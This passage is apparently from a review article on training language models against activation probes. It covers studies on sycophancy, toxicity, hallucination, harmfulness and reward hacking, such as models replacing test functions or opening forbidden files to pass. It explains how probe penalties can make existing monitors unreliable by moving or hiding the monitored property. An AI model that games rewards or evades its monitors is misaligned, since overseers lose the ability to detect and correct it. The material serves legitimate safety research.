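r′ = r − λs,

where r is the original reward and s the probe's score. To promote a property, an experimenter adds the score instead of subtracting it. As with preference pairs, the gradient can run only through the probability of the text, but the size of the score now matters.

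### Two terms in the gradient

Reinforcement learning can also send a gradient through the probe. To see how, let π_θ(τ) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes the reply τ, and let s_θ(τ) be the probe's score for that reply. The score depends on θ when the probe reads the model in training. The expected score is

ω(θ) = Σ π_θ(τ)·s_θ(τ),

where the sum covers all possible replies. A change in θ affects both factors, so the product rule gives two sums. Replacing ∇π with π·∇log π, which is equal to it, turns both into averages over the replies that the model writes:

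∇ω = E[s_θ(τ)·∇log π_θ(τ)] + E[∇s_θ(τ)]

The policy-gradient term, left of the plus sign, changes how often the model writes each reply. The score term, on the right, changes the score of a reply whose wording stays the same. Fel and colleagues give a more general version that scores every token and can give later tokens less weight.

A model with two parameters, u and v, illustrates the difference between the policy-gradient term and the score term. It writes a flattering reply with probability σ(u) and a neutral one otherwise. The probe gives the flattering reply a score of v and the neutral one a score of 0, so the expected score is σ(u)·v. At u = 0 and v = 1, the policy-gradient term is 0.25 and acts on u, while the score term is 0.5 and acts on v. Lowering u makes the model flatter less often, while lowering v reduces the probe's score for flattery without changing how often the model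 flatters.

Detaching the score, which means putting a stop-gradient on it, turns it into a constant that multiplies ∇log π. This removes the score term and leaves only the policy-gradient term. In fine-tuning on fixed texts, the model writes no replies, so the penalty acts only through the score term.

Even with detaching, the activations the probe reads change from one update to the next, as Fel and colleagues point out. In the example, u and v are separate, but in a real network the same weights determine both the text and the activations. If the probe instead reads a frozen copy of the starting model, the score of a given text cannot change.

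*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about policy-gradient methods in general. Because these methods never differentiate the reward, a probe penalty changes how strongly training encourages or discourages each reply, but no part of the gradient pushes the model toward writing the same reply with different activations. The proof covers methods that use a single number as the reward, including the usual ones for language models.

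The proof rules out direct pressure on the activations, but training can still change them as a side effect. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this even without a probe penalty. They trained models to write Python functions while showing them the test case, and penalized long answers, so that hardcoding the expected output earned the most reward. Deception probes fitted to other tasks had an AUROC of about 0.99 before this training and between 0.38 and 0.66 after it. A new probe fitted to the coding task reached 1.00, so a linear probe could still detect hardcoding. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the change in activations.

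### Choosing less flattering replies

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe penalty without updating the language model at all. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. It can grow when developers train a model on human preferences, perhaps because people like replies that agree with them. In that kind of training, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which replies people prefer. Papadatos and Freedman put their probe inside the reward model and subtracted its score S from the reward R:

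R̂ = R − λ·S

The researchers had 398 examples for training and testing the probe. At first they used only opinion questions, in which agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic, but this taught the probe to flag any agreement. So they added questions with known answers, and for these they labeled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The probe read layer 16 and classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

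They measured how much R and S varied among 32 replies to the same request, then set λ so that the typical spread of λ·S was 0.75 times that of R. This kept the original reward dominant. If the standard deviation were 2 for R and 3 for S, λ would be 0.5.

The language model then wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and the comment with the highest R̂ became its answer. The prompt said that the user liked the poem, said that the user disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comment written after a stated opinion was more positive than the one written without it. If a model ignored the user's opinion, its comments would be more positive equally often whether the user liked or disliked the poem. Starling-LM, an existing model, wrote more positive comments for 70% of poems that the user liked and 7% of those the user disliked, a gap of 63 points.

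With a reward model called UltraRM, choosing from more comments widened this gap under the original reward and narrowed it under R̂. With another reward model, the original reward already reduced the gap, and the penalty reduced it further. The weights never changed, so the method could not have lowered S by altering the activations for a given comment. However, one of the probe's four datasets also consisted of comments on poems that the user liked or disliked, so the test favored the method. Papadatos and Freedman left measuring any loss in other kinds of quality for later work.

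### Toxicity: preference pairs compared with a penalty

Wehner and Fritz tested two of the routes on the same model, a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training. The prompts were toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier labeled the model's replies as toxic or harmless, and each linear probe learned to predict those labels from the average activation at layer 20.

For the preference pairs, they compared one probe, the average of ten probes, and the text classifier itself. For the penalty, they trained the model on 10,000 toxic comments and tried to limit how toxic its replies became. After training, they measured the AUROC of held-out probes (earlier probes not used in that training) and of fresh probes.

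| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs labeled by the text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Pairs labeled by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Pairs labeled by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

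The starting model gave toxic replies to 22% or 23% of prompts. Preference training reduced this share, while the penalty only made it rise slightly less. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the penalty's apparent benefit is three replies, which could easily be chance. The drop from 23 to 14 toxic replies with one probe is larger, but still less than two standard errors if the two sets of replies are independent.

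Varying the penalty's weight, λ, gives another reason to doubt the penalty. In that experiment, 40% of replies were toxic without the penalty. With ten probes and weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the share ranged from 32% to 42% and did not fall steadily as the weight rose. This may be because the prediction loss trained the model to reproduce toxic comments, while the penalty acted only on its activations for those comments. Nothing in the objective directly discouraged the model from writing toxic replies.

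Toxicity remained easy to read in most of these models. Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-labeled pairs preserve the relevant features because the model needs them to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. Classifier-labeled pairs lowered the AUROC much more, but neither kind of pair sends a gradient through the probe, so the lack of a gradient cannot explain the difference. Each method was run only once, so the difference may not be reliable.

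### Rewards for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination, a model's tendency to present false claims as fact. Checking such claims usually requires a large model with web search, which is expensive to run on every reply during training. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of claims, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from the activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model they wanted to improve.

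The system has four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in a long answer.
2. Another estimates whether each claim is false.
3. The model receives each suspect claim separately and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
4. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.

The probe scores in the last step measure a desired property, so training raises them. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic. A reply that scores high on the probe but makes no sense therefore gets a low reward.

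During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. This removed the score term and kept changes in the new model's activations from affecting the reward, so the new model could increase its reward only by writing different text.

The complete system reduced hallucination by 58%, but most of this depended on running the probes alongside the model when it answered questions. The trained model by itself accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Successful retractions and corrections accounted for 13, and the remaining 35 came from placing them in the answer, which made the model hallucinate less in what it wrote next. The system also generated 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and used the probe scores to choose one.

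The reduction was 31% when the corrections were kept out of the answer. The original model, without reinforcement learning, did about as well when it used the same probes and put its own corrections in the answer. Much of the benefit therefore came from detecting false claims and prompting the model to reconsider them.

The detector found 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. Without corrections in the text, its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it did not reduce hallucination just by making fewer claims. Its scores barely changed on most standard benchmarks, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

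Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. Choosing among 256 possible corrections with the probes, which read Gemma's hidden layers, also led to success nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing with Gemma's own grades.

After training, the reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the new model or the frozen copy, although this test used only one training run. Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so its consistent errors could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this problem. They also warn that the model might learn to exploit the probes if training continued longer.

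### Penalty size and the pull towards the starting model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes another penalty, the KL term, which holds the model near its starting point. Training maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from their starting values. As Bhalla and colleagues explain, this objective has an exact solution:

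π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The best model multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. Subtracting λs from the reward multiplies the probability by a further factor of exp(−λs/β), so for a given s, the effect depends on the ratio λ/β.

Suppose a model has two possible replies to a programming problem. The honest reply has a starting probability of 90%, a reward of 1 and a probe score of 0.1. The cheating reply has a starting probability of 10%, a reward of 2 and a probe score of 0.9. The table gives the probability of cheating in the best model.

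| Penalty weight λ | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 23% |
| 1 | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 6% |

At λ = 0 and λ = 1, cheating still gets a higher reward than honesty after the penalty, and a larger β keeps the cheating rate closer to its starting value of 10%. At λ = 2, honesty gets the higher reward, and a larger β slows the decline in cheating. If the probe gave both replies the same score, λ would have no effect, and the model would cheat 45% of the time with the smaller β and 23% with the larger one. The KL term would still limit cheating, because it depends on how rarely the starting model cheats, not on the probe's scores.

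Taufeeque and colleagues found that raising either the probe penalty or the KL term made training much more likely to produce an honest model. With both high enough, the honest models passed all the tests as often as models trained without any incentive to cheat. This held for all four models studied. They used a task in which honest solutions were easy to find, and the starting models seldom hardcoded their answers. If the desired behavior were rare at the start, a strong KL term would discourage it too.

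### Stopping a model from gaming its reward

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probe penalties on tasks where reward hacking emerges in ordinary training. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in how a task is scored. In their main task, Qwen3-4B wrote code and could pass by replacing the function that tested its answers. They ran each version with ten random seeds. They had fitted their probe to examples of deception from other tasks, and it read the model being trained instead of a frozen copy.

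A standard penalty, equal to the reward for a correct answer, did not prevent reward hacking in most runs. A language model judge also failed in most runs. Simulated detectors that made random errors did as well or better, even when their accuracy was lower. A model can learn to exploit a detector that is consistently wrong about certain replies, but not one whose errors are random.

Wong and colleagues explain the success of a simulated detector with 90% accuracy by comparing expected rewards. A correct answer earns 3, and code that runs earns another 0.5. A successful cheat earns 3.5 but receives a penalty of 3 in 90% of cases, so its expected reward is 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and is mistakenly penalized in 10% of cases, so its expected reward is about 1.25. The two are equal at 82.5% accuracy, and below that cheating has the higher expected reward. For a real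 detector, the relevant figure is its accuracy on the replies the model currently writes, which can be much lower than its accuracy in tests before training.

They then compared penalizing the flagged replies with dropping them from training. Their training method compares the rewards of several replies to the same prompt. Replies with rewards above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The table shows how far each reply's reward is from the average in a group of four, before the method's final rescaling.

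| Reply | Original reward | No detector | Cheat penalized by 3 | Cheat dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 3.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | no effect |
| Solves the problem | 3.5 | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Fails | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Fails | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

Penalizing a flagged reply teaches the model to avoid it, while dropping the reply from training teaches the model nothing about it. Cheating could therefore spread even when the experimenters used the true labels to drop every reward hack, and it did in four of ten runs. They did not count a reply as a reward hack if it replaced the test function but also solved the problem. Those replies stayed in the training data, so the model still learned to replace the function.

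Runs had less reward hacking when the average penalty early in training was larger relative to the rest of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). Small or infrequent penalties had no effect. But when the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also tested for side effects that Taufeeque and colleagues' proof does not rule out. They ran the probe on the same replies using activations from the original model and from the trained one. After training with the standard penalty, the probe's scores were on average 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was largest at the probed layer, and it did not occur when they dropped flagged replies instead of penalizing them. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, even though no gradient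 passed through the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues had not found this effect when they used a penalty, so the result may depend on the task, the model or the probe.

A probe fitted to examples from the coding task itself suppressed reward hacking in repeats of the runs that had supplied the examples and in new runs, though in the new runs its scores for the same text fell by 0.32. Making such a probe also requires letting a model learn to cheat first. Without any detector, all the runs on the hardest set of problems ended in reward hacking, but only 60% did on the easiest.

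The experimenters combined these lessons in two other tasks by flagging more replies, using easier problems, and dropping flagged replies when the detector was a probe. In a medical task, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the original probe penalty had no effect. The improved method lowered reward hacking by 22.4 percentage points and performance by 1.2 points compared with no detector. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the model invented facts, and the improved probe method lowered reward hacking by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of such cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to cheat. Using a more capable language model as the judge, with a lower threshold for flagging replies, lowered reward hacking by 86.2 points.

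## Frozen, refitted and detached probes compared (2026)

Two studies from autumn 2026 trained the same language models to give fewer harmful answers but reached different conclusions about how to use the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Lena Libon and colleagues, recommends a refitted probe, with the gradient running through its score. Fel and colleagues reached lower harmfulness by detaching the score. The two studies ran different checks after training, which explains part of the disagreement.

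### A probe that follows the model

Most earlier studies added a probe's score to some other training goal. Libon and colleagues made the probe the only source of pressure towards better behavior. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset. Each training step then went as follows:

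1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless requests.
2. The probe gives every token of the answers a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful.
3. The model's weights change to lower the loss, with the gradient running back through z.
4. The probe stays fixed, trains further or starts again from scratch, depending on the experiment.

With a single probe, the probe's part of the loss is the average of max(0, 1 + z) over all tokens. A token with z = 2 adds 3 to the sum, and a token with z = −0.5 adds 0.5. A token with z at −1 or lower adds nothing, so this part of the loss no longer pushes its z down. The other part is a KL term that applies only to harmless conversations, so it protects general ability without preserving the harmful answers.

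After each model update, a refitted probe trained for up to 2,000 steps on the current model's activations for the same 1,500 labeled answers. Some runs used a single linear probe, and others used the set of sixteen non-linear ones.

They trained for 50 steps and considered only versions of the model that kept at least 95% of the original utility, which was the average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. From these, they chose the version that gave the least harmful answers on one set of prompts. The table shows how harmful the chosen models' answers were on 40 other requests, from 0 (harmless) to 1. In the prefilled test, an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues it.

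| Training | Mistral, direct | Mistral, prefilled | Llama, direct | Llama, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe, refitted | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe, new each time | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
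| Sixteen probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Sixteen probes, refitted | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sixteen probes, new each time | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Frozen probes helped little. Their loss fell to zero while the answers stayed harmful, because the activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted together until both lay on the harmless side of the fixed boundary. The same failure occurred in the earlier example where a penalty lowered every logit by 6. A refitted linear probe could follow the shift, and by the end its direction had turned by up to about 90°.

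The refitted probes also did better than preference training (DPO) in most of these tests. An exception was on Llama, against an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, where DPO with 750 pairs had the lowest score, 0.03, compared with 0.07 for sixteen refitted probes. In a separate comparison on Mistral that used the same pairs for every method, the probes' advantage over DPO nearly disappeared at 5,000 pairs.

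Utility fell slightly in all four runs with refitted probes. Instruction-following scores dropped by 0.01 to 0.07, although each score comes from only 100 prompts.

For honesty, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. They tested it with MASK, a benchmark in which a model is asked plainly for its belief and then pressured to contradict it. For example, the original model answered that the Earth isn't flat but wrote a post full of "proofs" of a flat Earth when a user asked for one. Training with refitted probes raised the share of honest answers from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, 70% with sixteen non-linear ones and 75% with a set of linear ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the experimenters picked each final model by its score on the same 100 prompts.

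### A recipe in place of a refusal

The less harmful models almost never refused. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. With refitted probes, the chosen models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests. Some replies reinterpreted the request as a harmless one, and others looked compliant but contained nothing usable. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026), an abstract on the same kind of training, also mentions replies that changed the subject.

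Many replies were broken text, especially from Mistral. Mistral's harm scores were therefore very low partly because it had stopped writing coherent answers to such requests. This can happen because the loss only penalizes certain activations and doesn't specify what a good reply looks like. The honesty training did not have this problem, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent and relevant.

The models trained with refitted probes resisted a known attack that finds the direction carrying refusal in a model and deletes it. The attack raised the harm score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but it changed the scores of the models trained with refitted probes by no more than 0.07, presumably because their safety did not depend on refusing.

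Ordinary fine-tuning was far more damaging. Libon and colleagues trained several of the Llama models further on 400 harmless conversations. The harm score of the model trained against sixteen refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama's rose from 0.11 to 0.12. They suggest, but did not test, that the safety lay in a small set of added weights that further training overrode. Someone who adapted such a model to an unrelated task could lose the safety training without noticing.

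### What fresh probes could still read

Libon and colleagues then trained fresh linear probes on the finished models. For harmfulness, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 after training with refitted probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For honesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Harmfulness was about as readable after training with frozen probes, so the information was still there even though those probes had failed.

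These tests used new examples from the dataset the probes were trained on. Other datasets gave similar results for harmfulness. But on MASK, a fresh honesty probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. The honesty probes were therefore never good at detecting the kind of lie MASK measures, though they remained good at detecting the kind they were trained on. The harmful answers in the main test are also openly harmful in their wording, which makes them easier to detect than harm the model conceals.

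### Detaching the score

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same two models, the same data and the same kind of KL term. They work at Goodfire, whose *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises its product, Silico, as a workspace for training and debugging AI models. Five of the researchers had also worked on Prasad and colleagues' hallucination study, which introduced rewards read from a frozen copy of the model.

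They detached the score, so no gradient ran through it, and gave each token a penalty for the harm that follows it:

G_t = z_t + γ·z_{t+1} + γ²·z_{t+2} + …

The discount γ makes distant harm count for less. If γ is 0.5 and three tokens score 0, 0 and 4, their penalties are 1, 2 and 4. Training therefore discourages an early word that leads the answer towards harm, even if the word is harmless in itself.

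To compute z, they averaged the activations for harmful answers and for safe answers, then measured how far each token's activation lay along the difference between the two averages. They tried this both on the model in training, recomputing the direction after each update, and on a frozen copy of the original model. The table compares these rewards with a linear probe trained using Libon and colleagues' method and with DPO on pairs ranked by a harm judge. Each cell gives the result for Mistral, then for Llama, and harm was again measured on 40 requests not used to choose the models.

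| Training | Harm | Safe but alarming-looking questions answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.72 | 91% / 89% | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.38 / 0.52 | 91% / 90% | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Refitted probe, gradient through score | 0.21 / 0.30 | 91% / 86% | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Detached score, current model | 0.01 / 0.02 | 72% / 73% | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Detached score, frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 67% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.85 |

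Utility was at least 96% of the original in every row, so the detached rewards achieved much lower harm at similar utility. But this measure excludes willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Mistral's answer rate on such questions, which the experimenters had not used to choose the models, fell from 91% to 67%. That would be a serious loss for many users. Each setting also had only one training run.

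The clearest difference, in the last column of the table, is that the original probe, fitted before training, stayed accurate when the score was detached but lost much of its accuracy when the gradient ran through the probe. Fel and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a gradient through a fixed probe to a run that otherwise influenced the model only through its words. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. A newly fitted linear probe still detected harmfulness in the models trained through a probe, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates.

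Longer training made both methods worse. After 400 updates with a gradient through the probe, the original probe's AUROC in Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. With the detached reward, answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which received low harm scores but weren't useful.

Probes can also lose some accuracy when training doesn't involve a probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes while a model learned from an ordinary coding reward. The score of a probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint reached 0.792 by the end. A study that attributes such a fall to a probe penalty therefore needs a comparison run without the penalty. Fel and colleagues had such a run, in which the original probe stayed at 0.87.

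### The same pattern in reward hacking

Fel and colleagues found a similar result when training Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a file it was told not to open contained the target. Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalties based on an internal score almost eliminated these attempts, whether or not the gradient ran through the score, and the share of puzzles solved without opening the file reached 96% to 98%.

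The task was unusually easy to do honestly because the target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt, so the model could learn to succeed without the file. Removing the cheating attempts from training worked in only one of three runs. Wong and colleagues had similarly found that cheating can spread when training only drops the flagged replies.

The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when the gradient ran through the score, but only to between 87% and 90% when it didn't. Newly trained linear probes reached 97% to 98% in all cases. The training also affected a chess task that the models weren't trained on. The starting model opened a forbidden file of best moves in 30% of games. It did so in at most 0.4% of games after training on the number puzzle with a penalty, and in 99% after training without one.

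### Why the two studies disagree

The word "frozen" means different things in the two studies. Libon and colleagues freeze the probe's parameters, but the model whose activations it reads keeps changing. Fel and colleagues use a frozen copy in which the network that produces the activations is also fixed, so moving the activations cannot lower the score. The frozen probe's failure is therefore not evidence against the frozen copy.

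Detaching the score seems to have mattered more than freezing the copy, since the detached reward did about as well on the current model as on the frozen one. But Fel and colleagues changed other things too. They used the difference between two averages instead of a trained probe, and penalized each token for later harm. They also tried many values of the discount and of the number of answers per request, which gave their method more chances to do well.

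The gap in harmfulness is also less certain than it looks in the table. In Libon and colleagues' own tests, a refitted linear probe scored 0.06 on Mistral and 0.22 on Llama, but Fel and colleagues' version of it scored 0.21 and 0.30. Sixteen refitted probes, which are not in the main comparison, scored 0.01 and 0.05. The two teams chose their final models by different rules, so the scores may not be exactly comparable, but the best versions of the two methods could be close.

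The results on monitoring hardly conflict. Libon and colleagues found that a fresh probe could read the property. Fel and colleagues confirmed this and also found that the probe fitted before training had become unreliable. A developer who can collect labeled examples and fit a new probe after training therefore loses little by letting the gradient through, but one who relies on an existing monitor could lose it without warning.

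### Penalizing reliance

Both harmfulness methods penalize what Fel and colleagues call expression, the presence of a property in the model's activations or output. Fel and colleagues contrast expression with reliance. To refuse a harmful request, for example, a model has to rely on recognizing harm, but it shouldn't express harm.

To penalize reliance, they measure how the output s would change if the activations z moved along the property's direction v. The simplest measure is the slope of the output in that direction, and the penalty is its average square:

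ν = ∇s(z)·v, with penalty λ·E[ν²]

Suppose the output is 0.5·z₁ + 0.3·z₂ and the second unit encodes the property. The output's slope with respect to z₂ is 0.3, so the squared penalty is 0.09λ. The decoder can remove this penalty by ignoring z₂, which leaves the property readable. Another version multiplies the slope by the amount of the property before squaring. If z₂ = 2, the product is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36λ. This penalty reaches zero if either the decoder ignores z₂ or the encoder stops producing it.

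Fel and colleagues saw both outcomes in a network that learned to tell land birds from waterbirds. All 2,066 training pictures showed waterbirds on water and land birds on land, so the bird and the background fit the labels equally well. They found the direction of the background using 64 birds that they had pasted onto both kinds of background. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background was 51.6% after ordinary training and 93% to 97.7% with reliance penalties on the last layer. The original probe for the background remained almost perfect with the plain slope but fell to chance with the most accurate penalties.

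As with the block towers, the correction required examples that separated the nuisance factor from the main label. It also required a suitable direction. With the encoder fixed, using the difference between averages as the direction gave about 90% accuracy on the worst group, while using a trained probe's direction gave about 80%. This fits Kumar and colleagues' warning that a probe may use features other than the property itself.

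In another test, the experimenters had a language model choose the suspicious features. The task was to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and every training patient with the condition also had a chest drain. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% when the training data were balanced. With the features the language model picked, some reliance penalties matched or exceeded the balanced result. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

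The sycophancy experiment is perhaps the most useful case because filtering the data had almost no effect. The language model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during preference training, which Fel and colleagues measured by how often it gave up an answer when a user objected. Yet a language model judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training pairs. This may be because the preferred replies mostly came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model that is much less sycophantic. Training on the difference could pass on the larger model's habits even if no single reply shows them.

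Fel and colleagues penalized the preference margin m in the DPO loss for depending on a sycophancy direction. The version of the penalty that multiplies the margin's slope along that direction by the amount of sycophancy kept sycophancy near its level before preference training and preserved most of the gains on other tests. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Several other reliance penalties failed, as did subtracting a score from the reward. The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly trained linear probe remained perfect.

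### Where a suppressed property goes

Across these experiments, Fel and colleagues observed three things that can happen to a property when its probe stops working: the network moves it to another direction in the same layer, erases it from the layer, or keeps it in a form that only a non-linear probe can read. They call this circumvention rather than obfuscation because gradient descent does not intend to hide anything.

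The background in the bird pictures gave an example of each. When the penalty acted on a fixed direction, information about the background moved to a new one. With some penalties, regularly updating the direction left the background unreadable to both linear and non-linear probes. When the experimenters applied LEACE to a middle layer during training, a fresh linear probe there did little better than chance, but a non-linear one had an AUROC above 0.98. The next two layers made the background readable by linear probes again, so the network could still have used it.

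To distinguish these cases, Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitor. Each level keeps less of the original probe than the one before.

| Level | Monitor | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | The property in its old direction |
| 2 | A fresh linear probe on the same layer | A property that has moved |
| 3 | A fresh non-linear probe on the same layer | A property in non-linear form |
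| 4 | A probe on another layer | A property that is easier to read elsewhere in the network |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The behavior itself, but not what the network encodes |

If level 1 fails and level 2 succeeds, as in the harmfulness experiments, the property has moved. If level 2 fails and level 3 succeeds, the property has become non-linear. Failure at level 3 suggests the property has left the layer, but a stronger probe might still find it. Fel and colleagues warn that their list of outcomes may be incomplete. For instance, a network might spread a property over several layers or tokens.

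### Whether to train on internal signals at all

In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Libon and colleagues report the objection that a model may learn to evade the tools people use to audit it while its behavior stays the same. This objection is strongest when the internal signal is the last independent check. If a developer trains on a model's outputs, the written reasoning and the activations can still show whether the improvement is real. If the developer trains on the activations too and the warning signs disappear, it is unclear how else to check.

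Libon and colleagues side with Neel Nanda, who argued in February 2026 that researchers should study both the benefits and the risks experimentally. Supporters of this research point out that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and they see no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on activations. Internal signals might also capture things that outputs cannot, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. To the worry about auditing, supporters reply that there are many ways to read a model, so non-linear probes, or probes for other properties, may still work after training has defeated a linear probe.

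Opponents answer that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Companies are likely to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it damages monitoring, and nobody may have checked the monitor that matters. Supporters take this as a reason to do the experiments before anyone uses the method on the most capable models.

Some supporters of the research worried more about refitted probes than frozen ones, because repeatedly refitting a probe to follow a property might eventually leave no form of the property that is easy to read. Libon and colleagues did not see this, but they trained for at most 50 steps. Fel and colleagues found that repeatedly deleting a property's direction in a very small network pushed the property into a non-linear form. The danger is therefore real in principle, but nobody has shown how long a large model could train before it appears.

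Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that developers will ultimately have to control what models learn during training, but that some training techniques are risky enough to avoid.

Other proposals would replace the ban with conditions. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would allow training on interpretability tools if no capabilities training happens at the same time or afterwards, because the model might then relearn the bad behavior in a form that is harder to detect. Developers would also have to run their safety evaluations on the version from before the interpretability training. In Libon and colleagues' work, 400 harmless conversations easily undid the safety training, which supports part of this concern, although the harm that returned was easy to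 see.

A proposal from August 2026 would let developers train on any measure of good behavior, including internal ones, if they keep other measures out of training and use them to check the result. These held-out measures must not resemble the one used in training, or both could fail together. When Fel and colleagues trained through a probe on layer 19, the original probes on other layers from about layer 6 onward also became less accurate, so a second probe on a nearby layer would not have been an independent check.
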